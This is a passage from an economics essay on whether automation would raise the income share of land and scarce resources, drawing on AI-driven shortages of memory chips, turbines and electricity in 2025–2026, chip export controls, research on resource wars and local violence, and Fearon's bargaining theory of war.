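Resources may have earned little in the past because there was too little labour to use them all. If a valley has 100 equally good fields but only enough workers for 60, nobody pays rent, because there is always another empty field. If robots then arrive that can farm all 100, with many robots left over, farmers compete for fields, and rents rise until a robot earns no more than its upkeep. Land's share of income goes from zero to most of the harvest, even though the amount of land hasn't changed.

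Unlike in this valley, good farmland and oil already earned rent in the real economy. The world's population doubled after 1970 without raising the share of income going to land and resources, which is some evidence that resources were not close to limiting output. But machines could multiply far more than people did. Eden and Kuruc, who studied the effects of changes in human population, warn against applying their result far outside historical experience.

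They calculate how low σ would have to be for the resource share to rise from 3 to 30 percent, the level at which they estimate a larger population would stop making people richer. That level is close to the one-third share at which accelerating growth ends in Trammell and Korinek's model. If the other inputs double relative to resources, σ has to be about 0.21 or lower. The table extends the calculation to larger increases.

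| Growth of other inputs relative to resources | Resource share reaches 30% if σ is at or below |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.21 |
| 10-fold | 0.47 |
| 100-fold | 0.64 |
| 10,000-fold | 0.78 |

The past half-century is good evidence against a σ of 0.2, unless resource-saving inventions hid its effects. It is much weaker evidence against 0.64 or 0.78, and either value would still let landowners gain a large share of income after full automation.

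Fagnart and colleagues model how the historical decline in rent could reverse. In their simulations, rent's share eventually rises as growth in the quantity of goods slows, unless producers can make goods with very little material. This result follows largely from the assumptions that other inputs cannot replace resources within a production process and that technology can raise resource productivity only up to a limit. Past prices cannot show whether such a limit exists or how far away it is.

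Inventors would also have less time to respond. If other inputs tripled relative to resources over the past 50 years, as in the earlier example, resource-saving technology had to improve by only about 2 percent a year to keep up. Automated research might speed up these improvements, but new mines and power plants would still take time to build. According to Jacks, the last long rise in commodity prices lasted from 1996 to 2010. An economy that doubled every two years would grow 128-fold in those 14 years. Resource owners could therefore earn very high quasi-rents for most of a boom, even if supply eventually caught up.

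## Prices and shortages in the current AI build-out

The AI build-out of 2025 and 2026 is a small boom of this kind. Memory chips, gas turbines and some electricity have become much more expensive. Their sellers are earning quasi-rents if supply can catch up, and lasting rents if it can't.

The shortages already seem to be slowing growth. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50 percent in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's 2026 report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The agency expects this use to triple by 2030, growth of about 25 percent a year. It considers much faster growth unlikely, partly because of shortages of chips and electrical equipment.

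### Memory chips

The steepest price rise has been in DRAM, the memory that holds data while a computer works on it. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, published in November 2026, reports that DRAM makers' revenue in the third quarter was 369 percent higher than a year earlier, at nearly $200 billion. They shipped only about 4 percent more memory, so the average price was about 4.5 times as high.

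A scarce input can quickly take a larger share of spending when buyers have no substitute for it. The market research firm TrendForce estimates that capital spending by large cloud companies will grow 98 percent in 2026 and another 50 percent in 2027. Its *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) puts DRAM and flash storage together at 47 percent of that spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. The table shows the resulting amounts, with total spending in 2025 set to 100.

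| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total capital spending | 198 | 297 |
| Memory | 93 | 202 |
| Everything else | 105 | 95 |

On these estimates, spending on everything except memory would fall by about 9 percent in 2027, during a record boom. Total spending is therefore a poor guide to how many data centres companies are building. TrendForce expects the companies to buy more memory as well as pay more for it, so higher prices explain only part of the rise in memory spending.

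Phone and PC shipments fell by about 20 percent as manufacturers competed with data centres for memory from the same factories. Samsung, the largest DRAM maker, earned a record operating profit of about $80 billion in the quarter, but its phone division lost money.

The shortage should eventually end, because companies can build more memory factories. *The IEA Weighs in*, a summary of the agency's findings, gives a lead time of one to two years for high-end memory. The IEA expects the shortage of the memory used in AI chips to last at least until the end of 2027, and suppliers expect tight supply into 2028 or beyond. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives TrendForce's forecasts for each quarter of 2027. Compounded, these forecasts show prices rising more slowly but still ending that year 8 to 31 percent above their level at the end of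 2026.

DRAM makers may also be prolonging the shortage. Three companies, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, produce most of the world's DRAM. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that manufacturers are restricting shipments and that industry sources expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50 percent over the next two to three quarters. The makers may be reserving memory for their largest customers. But if they are holding back chips they could sell, part of their profit comes from market power, and that part could continue even after they have enough factories to meet demand.

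### Gas turbines

Many data centre developers want gas-fired power, but gas turbines are scarce. GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, expects its 2026 orders to cost about 50 percent more per kilowatt than its 2025 orders (Ehsan, 2026, *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%*). The company's orders and reservations grew from 62 gigawatts in the third quarter of 2025 (GE Vernova, 2025) to 122 gigawatts a year later. In the third quarter of 2026, it shipped 5 gigawatts, signed contracts for another 11 and sold delivery slots for 2032.

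Supply is responding slowly. GE Vernova plans to raise its annual output from 20 gigawatts in 2026 to 24 in 2028 and 30 in 2030 (GE Vernova, 2026). At that pace, it would not finish its existing orders until 2031, even if it took no new ones.

Manufacturers have reason to be careful about expanding. About 20 years ago they expanded to meet a surge in electricity demand they expected from the internet. The surge never came, and some went out of business while others had more factories than they could use. If one manufacturer now expanded much faster than the others, prices could fall for all of them. Their extra profits are quasi-rents, which are temporary, but they could last for most of a decade.

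GE Vernova's plan amounts to growth of about 11 percent a year, even though it has orders equal to six years of current output. In Binder's calculations, an automated economy doubles in about a year if its owners reinvest nearly everything. GE Vernova, however, returned $3.9 billion to its shareholders in the first half of 2026. Evidently, a shortage and high profits are not enough to make owners expand as fast as they physically could, at least while they doubt that demand will last.

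AI may also be a smaller cause of the turbine shortage than Ehsan's title suggests. Only about 20 percent of GE Vernova's gas customers are buying for data centres, and most of the rest are traditional customers such as utilities. However, data centres could account for a larger share of the gigawatts than of the customers.

### Electricity prices near data centres

The best evidence on local electricity prices comes from PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 US states and Washington, DC. Its territory includes northern Virginia, where data centres are unusually concentrated. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power stations to be available in a future year. PJM (2026) reports that the price in the July 2026 auction reached the cap of $325 per megawatt-day, and that supply still fell 6,831 megawatts short of the reliability requirement.

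Only 525 megawatts, or 0.4 percent of what PJM bought, came from new plants and upgrades to existing ones, so nearly all the money at the capped price went to plants that already existed. That money looks like a quasi-rent, because investors can build more power stations. The cap makes it harder to judge how scarce power is and gives investors less reason to build.

PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics (2026), estimates that wholesale power in the first half of 2026 cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour with data centres and would have cost $103.40 without them, a difference of about 11 percent. Howland (2026), in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*, reports that data centres accounted for nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four capacity auctions.

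The price of wholesale power has risen by much more than 11 percent, however. Power cost 46 percent more in the first seven months of 2026 than a year earlier, an increase of $36.96 per megawatt-hour (Utility Dive, 2026). The monitor attributes $10.48 of the 2026 price to data centres' effect on the auctions, which can therefore explain at most 28 percent of the increase. The full effect of data centres could be larger, since the monitor leaves out what they add to energy and transmission prices. Fuel costs also rose, and the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) links higher generation costs in many regions to war in the Middle East.

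In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Ontiveros (2026) mainly blame PJM for the price increase. They work at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own model of the US grid. They reconstructed the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and they estimate that errors in PJM's model cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Demand and auction design may both have contributed, because a badly designed auction can turn a moderate increase in demand into a large increase in price.

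Some of the demand may never appear, because the monitor's figures include data centres that PJM only forecasts. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* that the monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM in November 2026 to postpone its December auction until it removed data centres from the forecast. They warned that consumers could otherwise pay billions of dollars unnecessarily.

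Data centres don't raise electricity prices everywhere. The IEA points out that on a grid with spare capacity, steady new demand can lower prices by spreading fixed costs over more electricity. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) compares US states with countries in Europe and Asia between 2019 and 2024 and finds that growing demand did not necessarily make electricity more expensive.

### Grid connections, sites and water

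A data centre also needs a connection to the grid. BusinessGhana's *Data centers now attract more investment than finding new oil supplies* reports waits of up to a decade in northern Virginia and a pause on new requests in Dublin until 2028. Worldwide, more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including wind and solar farms and batteries as well as data centres, are stuck in queues, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*.

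The IEA estimates that better grid technology and more flexible rules could make room for up to 1,600 gigawatts of the projects waiting to connect to the grid. Nearly two-thirds of the queue may therefore result from how grid operators use their existing lines. Some data centre developers try to avoid the wait by generating their own power, but of the 70 gigawatts they have proposed, only 5.6 are under construction. An onsite gas plant also needs 30 to 70 percent more capacity than the data centre uses, because it cannot draw on the grid when a turbine fails.

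Data centre sites are the most likely source of lasting rent. Kauf reports that 19 of the 21 large AI data centres under construction in the US are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people. But a circle with a 65-kilometre radius covers about 13,000 square kilometres, and much of that is usually countryside. Most of a site's value may come from its grid connection, and a new power line would give neighbouring fields the same advantage. Rents would last longer where local governments limit permits, as voters in many US towns now want them to.

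Water is also scarce in some places. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* estimated that US data centres consumed about 66 billion litres on site in 2023, less than half of what the country's public water systems withdraw in a day. One large data centre can still matter in a dry region, but its owner can choose a cooling system that uses less water and more electricity.

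Some minerals are in short supply for political reasons. The IEA notes that a few producers, notably China, dominate the supply of minerals critical to data centre power equipment, and that trade restrictions have targeted some of them. Other countries could open mines and refineries, so the income from such restrictions is more like a quasi-rent than a rent, even if replacing the supply takes many years.

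### Cheaper AI and open models

Hardware has become more expensive, but the cost of a fixed AI task has fallen quickly. The IEA estimates that better software and hardware have cut the energy used per task at least tenfold a year. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model that performs as well as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Tokens are the pieces of words that models process.

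Improvements this fast can outweigh a severe shortage. If a task needs a tenth as much memory as it did a year ago, and memory costs 4.5 times as much, the memory for that task costs 55 percent less. The IEA's tenfold figure is for energy, and memory requirements may have fallen more slowly, but the ideas prediction is that scarcity will ease through improvements of this kind.

The savings from better ideas have not reduced total demand for hardware or power. If energy per task fell tenfold in 2025 while AI-focused data centres used 50 percent more electricity, they could have done about 15 times as many of the same tasks, but AI companies reported only about three times as many users. People probably responded to the savings by using much of the remaining capacity for larger, harder tasks, since an AI agent can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a simple text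 answer.

Cheap AI has also spread through open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone with suitable hardware can run them. In late 2026 the best of these models were Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. A company with a leading model can therefore charge extra for its lead only temporarily, so this income is a quasi-rent as well. Users of an open model still pay for chips and electricity, so the owners of those resources gain from the extra use.

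### From more ideas to more output

Software is a good test of whether abundant ideas become abundant goods, because finished programs are non-rival. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

Weak links such as testing and deciding what to build could explain the gap. In the earlier formula with σ = 0.5, making 2.8 times as much code produces 1.3 times as many releases if coding is about 36 percent of the work. Even unlimited code would then raise releases by only 56 percent. People also have limited time to try new programs, which may explain the download figures. However, counts of releases and downloads miss improvements to programs that people already use.

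The increase in ideas is even larger in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), Binder, again writing as djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as solved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. But the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had grown 2.1 percent in a year, at the low end of the range for the past two years.

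These two figures are hard to compare. A theorem raises measured output only when someone uses it to make or improve something that people pay for, which can take decades. If its discoverers publish it for free, much of its value may never appear in GDP. The productivity figure covers the year to the third quarter of 2026, so many of the mathematical results came too late to affect it.

Growth of 2.1 percent also gives little basis for choosing between the forecasts. In the modest scenario by Korinek and colleagues, ordinary changes in productivity could easily hide AI's effect through 2030. In their extreme scenario, productivity would have to accelerate dramatically within the next few years. For now, the data are mainly evidence against the idea that a surge in discoveries raises output within months.

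### Judging the long run from a few years of prices

Prices over two or three years depend heavily on how long factories take to build. Companies have been making more memory for decades, though it might look like a fixed factor in data from 2026 alone. We therefore can't infer the long-run σ for land or energy from today's shortages.

Energy prices are weak evidence for a different reason. AI is still a small part of the energy market. The IEA expects all data centres to use around 3 percent of the world's electricity in 2030. It also estimates that faster economic growth from AI would raise world energy demand by only 1 to 4 percent by 2035, partly because that growth would be mostly in office work and other knowledge-based services. An economy full of robot factories would need far more energy, so moderate energy prices now would not show that energy will stay cheap.

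Share prices should reflect investors' longer-term expectations. The IEA found that AI had not raised the value of energy companies in general since the launch of ChatGPT, but that the shares of turbine makers, electrical equipment manufacturers and some nuclear companies had become more closely tied to AI. Investors apparently expect AI to benefit the makers of scarce equipment more than the owners of energy. They may also not expect full automation, in which case share prices contain little information about it.

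We should learn more once new factories open. If memory is still very expensive in the early 2030s, either its makers are limiting output or they depend on an input whose supply investment cannot increase. If memory and turbines get cheaper while well-connected sites keep rising in price, income will be moving towards land, in line with the resource prediction.

### Chip export controls

Governments can also decide who gets a scarce input. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires companies to get licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese labs had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. *The Business Times* reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to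 double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

If that estimate is right, access to computing power, a rival input, largely determines how fast Moonshot can produce new models. The estimate is second-hand, and some data centres may obtain licences, so the actual delay could be shorter. Chip rules don't stop Moonshot from using published research and other labs' open models, but it needs computing power to build on them.

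A country has to transport oil to where it will be burned, but a lab can use a chip on another continent over the internet. Rules that cover only chip exports therefore leave a large gap, and closing it means finding out who is using each data centre.

The controls also affect people outside China. Because the best open-weight models come from Chinese labs, slower Chinese releases would leave users everywhere with older free models. The US might extend its lead in AI while the rest of the world lost some of the benefit of these models, which are non-rival goods.

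Any such lead depends on China being unable to make comparable chips. Unlike oil fields, chip factories can be built in China, and the controls give Chinese chip makers more customers at home. Access to chips is therefore a temporary source of power, though a few years could matter a great deal if AI progress stays this fast.

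## Evidence on whether scarce resources cause wars

A country that lacks a resource can buy it, find a substitute or take it by force. In *A Dynamic Theory of Resource Wars*, Acemoglu, Golosov and colleagues (2011) analyze when a country has an incentive to use force. In their model, one country owns the entire stock of an exhaustible resource such as oil. Another country buys the resource with consumer goods and decides each year how much to spend on weapons and whether to invade. An invasion captures part of the remaining stock and destroys the rest, and a better-armed invader captures more.

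### Scarcity and the value of what remains

The temptation depends on the *elasticity of demand*, written here as ε, which is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 percent. As a resource runs down, each barrel becomes more expensive, but fewer barrels are left. If ε is constant, the value of a remaining stock e is proportional to

e^(1 − 1/ε).

With ε = 0.5, the exponent is −1, so halving the stock doubles the value of what remains. With ε = 2, the exponent is 0.5, so halving the stock cuts the value of what remains by about 30 percent.

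In the simplest version of the model, a buyer can capture the whole stock with a fixed quantity of weapons. By invading, it gains everything it would otherwise have paid for the resource, minus the cost of the weapons. When ε is below 1, this gain grows as the stock shrinks and eventually exceeds any fixed cost. When ε is above 1, the gain shrinks, so a buyer that prefers peace now will prefer it even more later. The change can be slow. For example, at an interest rate of 4 percent and with ε = 0.5, the buyer uses about 2 percent of the stock a year, and the value of the rest doubles about every 35 years.

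Acemoglu and colleagues cite estimates of the price elasticity of demand for oil (ε) of 0.01 to 0.1 over short periods, and higher but still below 1 over long ones. Such estimates can hold only for modest changes in supply. At ε = 0.1, a 5 percent cut in supply raises the price by about 67 percent and total spending by about 59 percent. Halving the supply would multiply the price by about 1,000, and drivers would switch to electric cars long before that. Once a substitute caps the price, a smaller stock is worth less in total. War is inevitable in the model only if demand stays inelastic at any price, an assumption that roughly contradicts the ideas prediction.

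### How sellers can cause or prevent a war

Suppose many small firms own the oil and all expect the country that buys it to invade in 2050. Each firm will lose whatever it has not sold by then, so it sells everything earlier. The buyer would find empty wells in 2050, so it would do better to invade in 2049. That gives the firms a reason to sell even sooner. Acemoglu and colleagues call this the "unraveling of peace". No firm is large enough to stop it by holding back its own oil.

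If firms can extract as fast as they like, demand is inelastic, and the buyer can capture enough of the stock, war breaks out immediately, however much it costs either country. If pumps and pipelines limit extraction, firms run them at full capacity and war comes later.

The owner's government may be able to prevent this by controlling production and prices. When demand is inelastic, the government slows extraction, which keeps the stock larger and less valuable and gives the buyer less reason to arm. But the government cannot commit to offering good terms in future years, so the buyer stays armed to secure them, and the owner pays for those weapons through lower prices.

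In an invented example, a war would cost the owner $100 billion, including the oil destroyed. If the buyer's weapons cost $3 billion a year, then at 5 percent interest, paying for them forever is equivalent to a single payment of $60 billion, and the owner pays to keep the peace. If they cost $6 billion a year, the equivalent is $120 billion, and the owner does better to accept war. Regulation can therefore cause a war that would not have happened in a competitive market, where the buyer arms only when it is about to invade.

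Competition among buyers makes the problem worse. In one version of the model, each of ten rival buyers spends 80 percent more on weapons than each of two would, for the same amount of oil per buyer.

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the theory with the War of the Pacific, which Chile fought against Bolivia and Peru from 1879 to 1884. Chile and Bolivia had long disputed their desert border without fighting, until the desert turned out to contain valuable nitrates, which were used as fertiliser and in explosives. British farmers kept buying nitrates when the price rose, which suggests demand was inelastic. Treaties in 1866 and 1872 were meant to share the revenue and regulate the industry, but they failed. Nitrates provided at least 20 percent of the Peruvian government's revenue before the war and about 48 percent of the Chilean government's after it.

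Chemists later learned to make fertiliser from nitrogen in the air, and the deposits lost most of their value. But industrial production began in 1913, almost three decades after the war ended. A substitute prevents a war only if it arrives in time, or if governments expect it to. Expectations can also cause wars. Bolivia and Paraguay fought from 1932 to 1935 over the Gran Chaco, which people wrongly believed to contain large oil deposits. Acemoglu and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate the theory, so the cases show how scarcity can lead to war but not how often it does.

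### From oil to land

The elasticity of demand plays much the same role here as σ plays in the models with fixed land. Below 1, scarcity raises the total value of the scarce thing, and above 1 it lowers it. But the two elasticities measure different things. σ describes how easily machines replace land in production, while ε describes how much buyers cut back when land gets more expensive. In the fixed-land model, if the number of machines doesn't change,

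ε = σ / (1 − land's share of income).

With σ = 0.5 and a land share of 5 percent, ε is about 0.53. If half the land disappeared, landowners' total income would rise from 5 to about 9. After all other inputs grow 100-fold, land's share is 84 percent and ε is about 3. Losing half the land would then cut landowners' income from 1,412 to 834, because land limits output so tightly that the economy would shrink by nearly half.

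So the spiral of shrinking stocks and rising value doesn't apply to a heavily automated economy, even when land is hard to replace. Farming or building on land also doesn't use it up. Land becomes more valuable in such an economy because the growing number of machines increases demand for it, whatever the value of σ.

The value of seizing land, relative to the size of the economy, does depend on σ. If σ is 0.5, a state that seized all of a neighbour's land would collect rent worth 84 percent of the neighbour's income. If σ is 2, the rent would be about half a percent of that income, which would rarely justify a war. These figures are inferred by combining two models that economists built for other purposes, and they leave out everything a war would destroy.

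### Whether conquest pays

Even territory rich in resources may cost more to conquer than it is worth. Coe and Markowitz (2021), in *Crude Calculations*, point out that a country's productivity has two opposing effects on this cost. A more productive country needs fewer people and machines to conquer a given territory, but each of them would have produced more in civilian work. If C is productivity in civilian work and M is productivity in war, the cost of conquest is roughly proportional to C/M. If C triples and M doubles, the country gives up 50 percent more civilian output for the same conquest.

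Whether rising productivity makes conquest more or less profitable depends on where a country directs its research. Coe and Markowitz find that since at least 1950, investment in innovation has gone mainly to civilian uses. Rising productivity should therefore have made conquest less profitable.

To check this, they use the costs of comparable wars to estimate how profitable conquering the Persian Gulf's oil and gas reserves would be for the United States and for Iraq, which differ enormously in productivity. The US would need fewer resources to conquer the reserves, but those resources would be far more valuable at home. On balance, higher productivity makes conquest less profitable, and generally unprofitable for today's most productive states. The same reserves were a more profitable target for Iraq, which invaded Kuwait in 1990.

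The estimate is a demanding test of the idea, but it covers only two conquerors and one region. Past wars may also overstate the cost of seizing oil. If the invading armies had other aims, such as installing a new government, a state that wanted only the oil might have spent less.

### Robots as soldiers and occupiers

Coe and Markowitz's result depends on people and machines being valuable at home, which might stop being true. The next table shows the fixed-land model's results once all other inputs have grown 100-fold. The last column shows the number of machines a hectare's rent would pay for, as a multiple of the number at the start.

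| σ | Rent per hectare | Pay per machine | Machines per hectare's rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 282 times the initial level | 3% of the initial level | 10,000 times as many |
| 1 | 79 times | 79% | 100 times as many |
| 2 | 9.5 times | 96% | 10 times as many |

If land is hard to replace, machines produce so little at home that sending them to war sacrifices almost no output, while the land they could capture is extremely valuable. Both changes favour conquest. If land is easy to replace, a machine still produces nearly as much as before, and there is much less to gain from conquest. This is an inference from the model, since no historical data cover such an economy. It suggests that Coe and Markowitz's finding would still hold under the ideas prediction but might not under the resource prediction.

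Robots could also lower the cost of occupation. Gartzke (2023), in *Economic Freedom, Development and Casualties in Interstate Conflict*, argues that rich countries gain little from occupying territory, partly because controlling a hostile population takes a lot of expensive labour. An occupier whose machines could patrol streets and run mines would not have this problem. It also might not need local people to work, which would remove one reason to treat them well.

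But cheap robots would also help defenders. When Acemoglu and colleagues let the resource owner arm as well, both countries buy the same quantity of weapons, so the fraction of the stock that the country buying the resource could capture stays the same. If demand is inelastic, both countries spend more on weapons as the resource runs down, but conquest gets no easier. Automation might have the same effect, unless one country automates well before the other.

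The history of military machinery is mildly reassuring. According to *Rise and fall of armies*, the share of the population serving in the military rose until the early 20th century and has fallen for about a hundred years since. Conquest has become less common as machines have replaced soldiers. But machines also made workers more valuable at home during that period, which full automation might not do.

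### States that live off land

If high rents encourage conquest, countries that depend on them should compete more for territory. Markowitz, Mulesky, Graham and Fariss tested this in a 2020 paper, which *Why Land-Oriented Economies Still Fight for Territory* summarises. They measured how much states depended on income from land ("land orientation") over 200 years and compared this with military competition over territory.

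Land-oriented states competed more for territory across 160 different specifications, and among both democracies and autocracies. Their share of the world's states has fallen, which could help explain why large conquests have become rare. Land orientation could also explain why some states still want territory even though conquest has become less profitable.

All 160 regressions use the same history, so they are not 160 independent tests. They show that the result doesn't depend on one choice of control variables, but a factor missing from all of them could still explain it. Causation may also run in both directions, since a state that conquers farmland will get more of its income from farmland.

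Markowitz, Fariss and McMahon (2019) argue in *Producing Goods and Projecting Power* that states with little income from land care less about controlling territory and more about reaching distant markets. A state can use its navy to protect trade routes as well as to seize islands, so economic change may alter how states use military power without reducing how much of it they have.

If the resource prediction is right, countries that now live mainly off labour and capital would become land-oriented again, reversing the historical trend. If the historical pattern held, they would then compete more for territory. But the land-oriented states of the past were mostly poor and agricultural. Nobody has observed a rich, automated country that lives mainly off land, and such a country might have much more to lose in a war.

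### Commodity prices and local violence

Wars between states are too rare for a reliable test of whether valuable resources cause fighting. Violence within countries is much more common, and changes in world prices provide something close to an experiment. When Chinese demand raises the price of copper, local politics around a particular African mine did not cause the increase. If violence then increases near copper mines and not elsewhere, the price is probably the reason.

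Berman, Couttenier and colleagues (2017), in *This Mine is Mine!*, applied this method to all of Africa from 1997 to 2010. They divided the continent into squares about 55 kilometres across and recorded whether each one had any violence in a given year and which of 14 minerals its mines produced. They compared violence in the same mining area at different mineral prices, controlling for anything that affected the whole country that year.

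Berman and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation rise in a mineral's price, a typical-sized swing, increased the yearly probability of violence in an area that mined it from 16.9 to 22.5 percent. They estimate that the boom in mineral prices accounted for 14 to 24 percent of average violence across African countries in the period they studied. The effect was larger for minerals that earned more rent and smaller in countries with less corruption, but democracy made little difference to it.

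Mines also helped violence spread. After a rebel group captured a mining area, it fought about three times as much as before, including in other parts of the country. This suggests that money helps cause war by making it possible to fight, because a group that controls a gold mine can buy weapons and pay wages. But it doesn't rule out other causes, such as anger over pollution or jobs that went to outsiders.

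Studies of whole countries have given less consistent results. Berman and colleagues note that Lei and Michaels found more conflict after oil discoveries, while Cotet and Tsui found no effect once they compared each country only with itself over time. Bazzi and Blattman found no link between commodity prices and the start of conflicts. Fighting concentrated in one region, such as the Niger Delta, may not show up in national data. Local data could show more violence near a mine only because fighters moved there from elsewhere, with no increase in total violence. The finding that groups fight more in other places after capturing a mine makes that explanation less likely.

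The type of commodity also matters. In *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, Dube and Vargas (2013) studied Colombia's civil war using data on about 900 municipalities from 1988 to 2005. They distinguish two effects. When wages fall, workers give up less income by joining an armed group (the *opportunity cost effect*). When there is more wealth to steal, violence becomes more profitable (the *rapacity effect*).

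In *Resource Curse in Reverse*, Dube and Vargas tested the first effect with coffee, which takes many workers to grow. They report that larger harvests in Brazil and Vietnam cut its world price by 73 percent between 1998 and 2003. Violence increased more in the municipalities that grew more coffee. They tested the second effect with oil, which takes few workers to produce. A higher oil price did little to raise wages but gave local governments more money, and violence rose in the oil region. They found the same pattern in six other agricultural and resource sectors.

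The resource prediction is that automation will lower wages and raise rents. In Colombia, each of these changes increased violence on its own, and full automation could bring both at once to the whole world. An abundance of machines therefore does not guarantee peace within countries, even if no country invades another.

Two things could weaken this inference. First, wages would matter less if people had other income, from investments or the state. Second, armed groups recruit people because people are useful in a fight, and if robots fight better, a government with many of them could defend a mine against thousands of unemployed men with rifles. There would be less rebellion, but governments would also have one less reason to care whether the unemployed are angry. The African and Colombian evidence comes from places where the state was too weak to control its own territory, so it is weak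 evidence about countries where the state is strong.

### Conflict over policy

Gartzke accepts that prosperity reduces fighting over resources, but doubts that it makes states peaceful. In his account, states care about resources, which one state can gain only by depriving another, and about policies, such as who governs a country or which alliance it joins. Several states can benefit from the same policy. Iraq fought alone in the 1991 Gulf War because any ally would have wanted a share of Kuwait's oil. The US assembled a coalition with 33 other countries. Each member could benefit from restoring Kuwait's independence without reducing its value to the others.

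As countries grow richer, they find it cheaper to buy raw materials than to conquer them. They can also send forces far from home more easily. Gartzke's earlier research found that developed countries fight less over territory and more over policy, often at a distance.

His 2023 paper tests one consequence of this. If conflicts over territory are the deadliest, wars involving rich countries should kill fewer soldiers on both sides. Gartzke finds that they do, using three datasets that together cover 1816 to 2000. Poor countries also lose fewer soldiers against rich opponents than against poor ones. Rich countries' use of machines in place of soldiers would not explain this, because it would protect their own soldiers but not those of a poor opponent.

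The test is indirect because it measures deaths rather than motives. A rich country might defeat a poor one so quickly that few people die on either side. In one of the additional checks, development has no clear effect on deaths until Gartzke accounts for population.

The two world wars are the hardest cases for Gartzke's view. He argues that the great powers fought them over how the international system would work, not over property. That fits the second war poorly, since Germany wanted land in eastern Europe, and Gartzke himself compares Russia's invasion of Ukraine to that ambition. But if his reading is right, rich countries seldom have policy disputes worth a major war, and when they do, they can kill on a scale that poor countries cannot.

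The ideas prediction could therefore come true without bringing peace. Better solar panels and substitute materials would remove reasons to seize oil fields, but they wouldn't settle who governs Taiwan or how much power a state should give its AI systems. States could also come into conflict over access to non-rival goods such as AI models.

Buying a resource instead of conquering it also requires a willing seller. In the eighth century BC, the Assyrian king Tiglath-Pileser III controlled the cedar forests of Lebanon and banned timber exports to Egypt, which had no good substitute for such tall trees. Egypt responded by supporting rebellions against Assyrian rule in Palestine, which Acemoglu and colleagues interpret as an attempt to reopen the trade. Export controls on AI chips could give the targeted country a similar motive, at least until it can make its own.

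Gartzke expects the greatest danger to come from countries that gain military strength before their interests change. In the past, industrialisation slowly produced both weapons and the prosperity that made conquest less attractive. Automation could let a country build a large robot army within a few years, while its leaders still think about territory as they did when land and population were the main sources of power.

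## Models and experiments on bargaining between AI-empowered actors

A country that builds a large robot army may never have to use it. War destroys machines, cities and people, so both sides would gain by agreeing in advance to the settlement that fighting would have produced. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why countries sometimes fight anyway. The answer applies to any two parties that can hurt each other, including *AI-empowered actors*, meaning states, firms, people or AI systems whose economic or military capacity comes mainly from AI.

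### Why some deal beats war

Let the prize be worth 1, and let p be A's chance of winning all of it in a war against B. Fighting costs the two sides c_A and c_B, measured as fractions of the prize. On average, A gets p − c_A from a war and B gets 1 − p − c_B. Both prefer peace if A's share x satisfies

p − c_A < x < p + c_B.

If A and B can fight over a prize worth 1, A has a 60 percent chance of winning, and war costs each side 0.1, then A expects 0.5 from fighting and B expects 0.3. Any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than war. A gets a larger share if it is stronger, but the width of the range depends only on the costs.

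Since those costs are relative to the prize, the range narrows when the prize's value grows faster than the cost of war. Suppose a war over land costs each side 10% of the land's value today, and this cost grows in proportion to output. In the earlier fixed-land example, all inputs except land grow 100-fold. With σ = 0.5, output rises 17-fold and land rent 282-fold, so each side's cost falls to about 0.6% of the land's value. With σ = 2, output rises 91-fold and rent less than tenfold, so the cost rises to almost the land's full value. A deal is still possible in both cases, but with σ = 0.5 there is almost no room for error.

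### How bargaining breaks down

Secrets are one reason rivals misjudge their chances of winning a conflict, and such errors can prevent a deal. In Fearon's example, two countries are dividing $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If each has an even chance of winning, each expects $30 from fighting, and many splits would satisfy both. If each is certain that it would win, each expects $80, so no split of the $100 can satisfy both.

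Sharing information may not settle the disagreement, because each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal. Revealing real strength can also destroy it. For example, a country that shows its rival a flaw in the rival's power grid can't use that flaw once the rival has fixed it. When war costs each side 0.1 of the prize, the two can disagree about A's chances of winning by up to 20 percentage points and still find a deal, but when it costs each side 0.006, a disagreement of little more than one point is enough to rule out a deal.

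Some stakes seem impossible to divide, such as which of two princes becomes king. Fearon finds indivisibility a less convincing explanation for war, because the loser can accept money or some other concession instead. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and Mafia bosses apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Land, chips and electricity are easy to divide. Only one country can be first to build a dominant AI system, but it could still share the income or the computing power.

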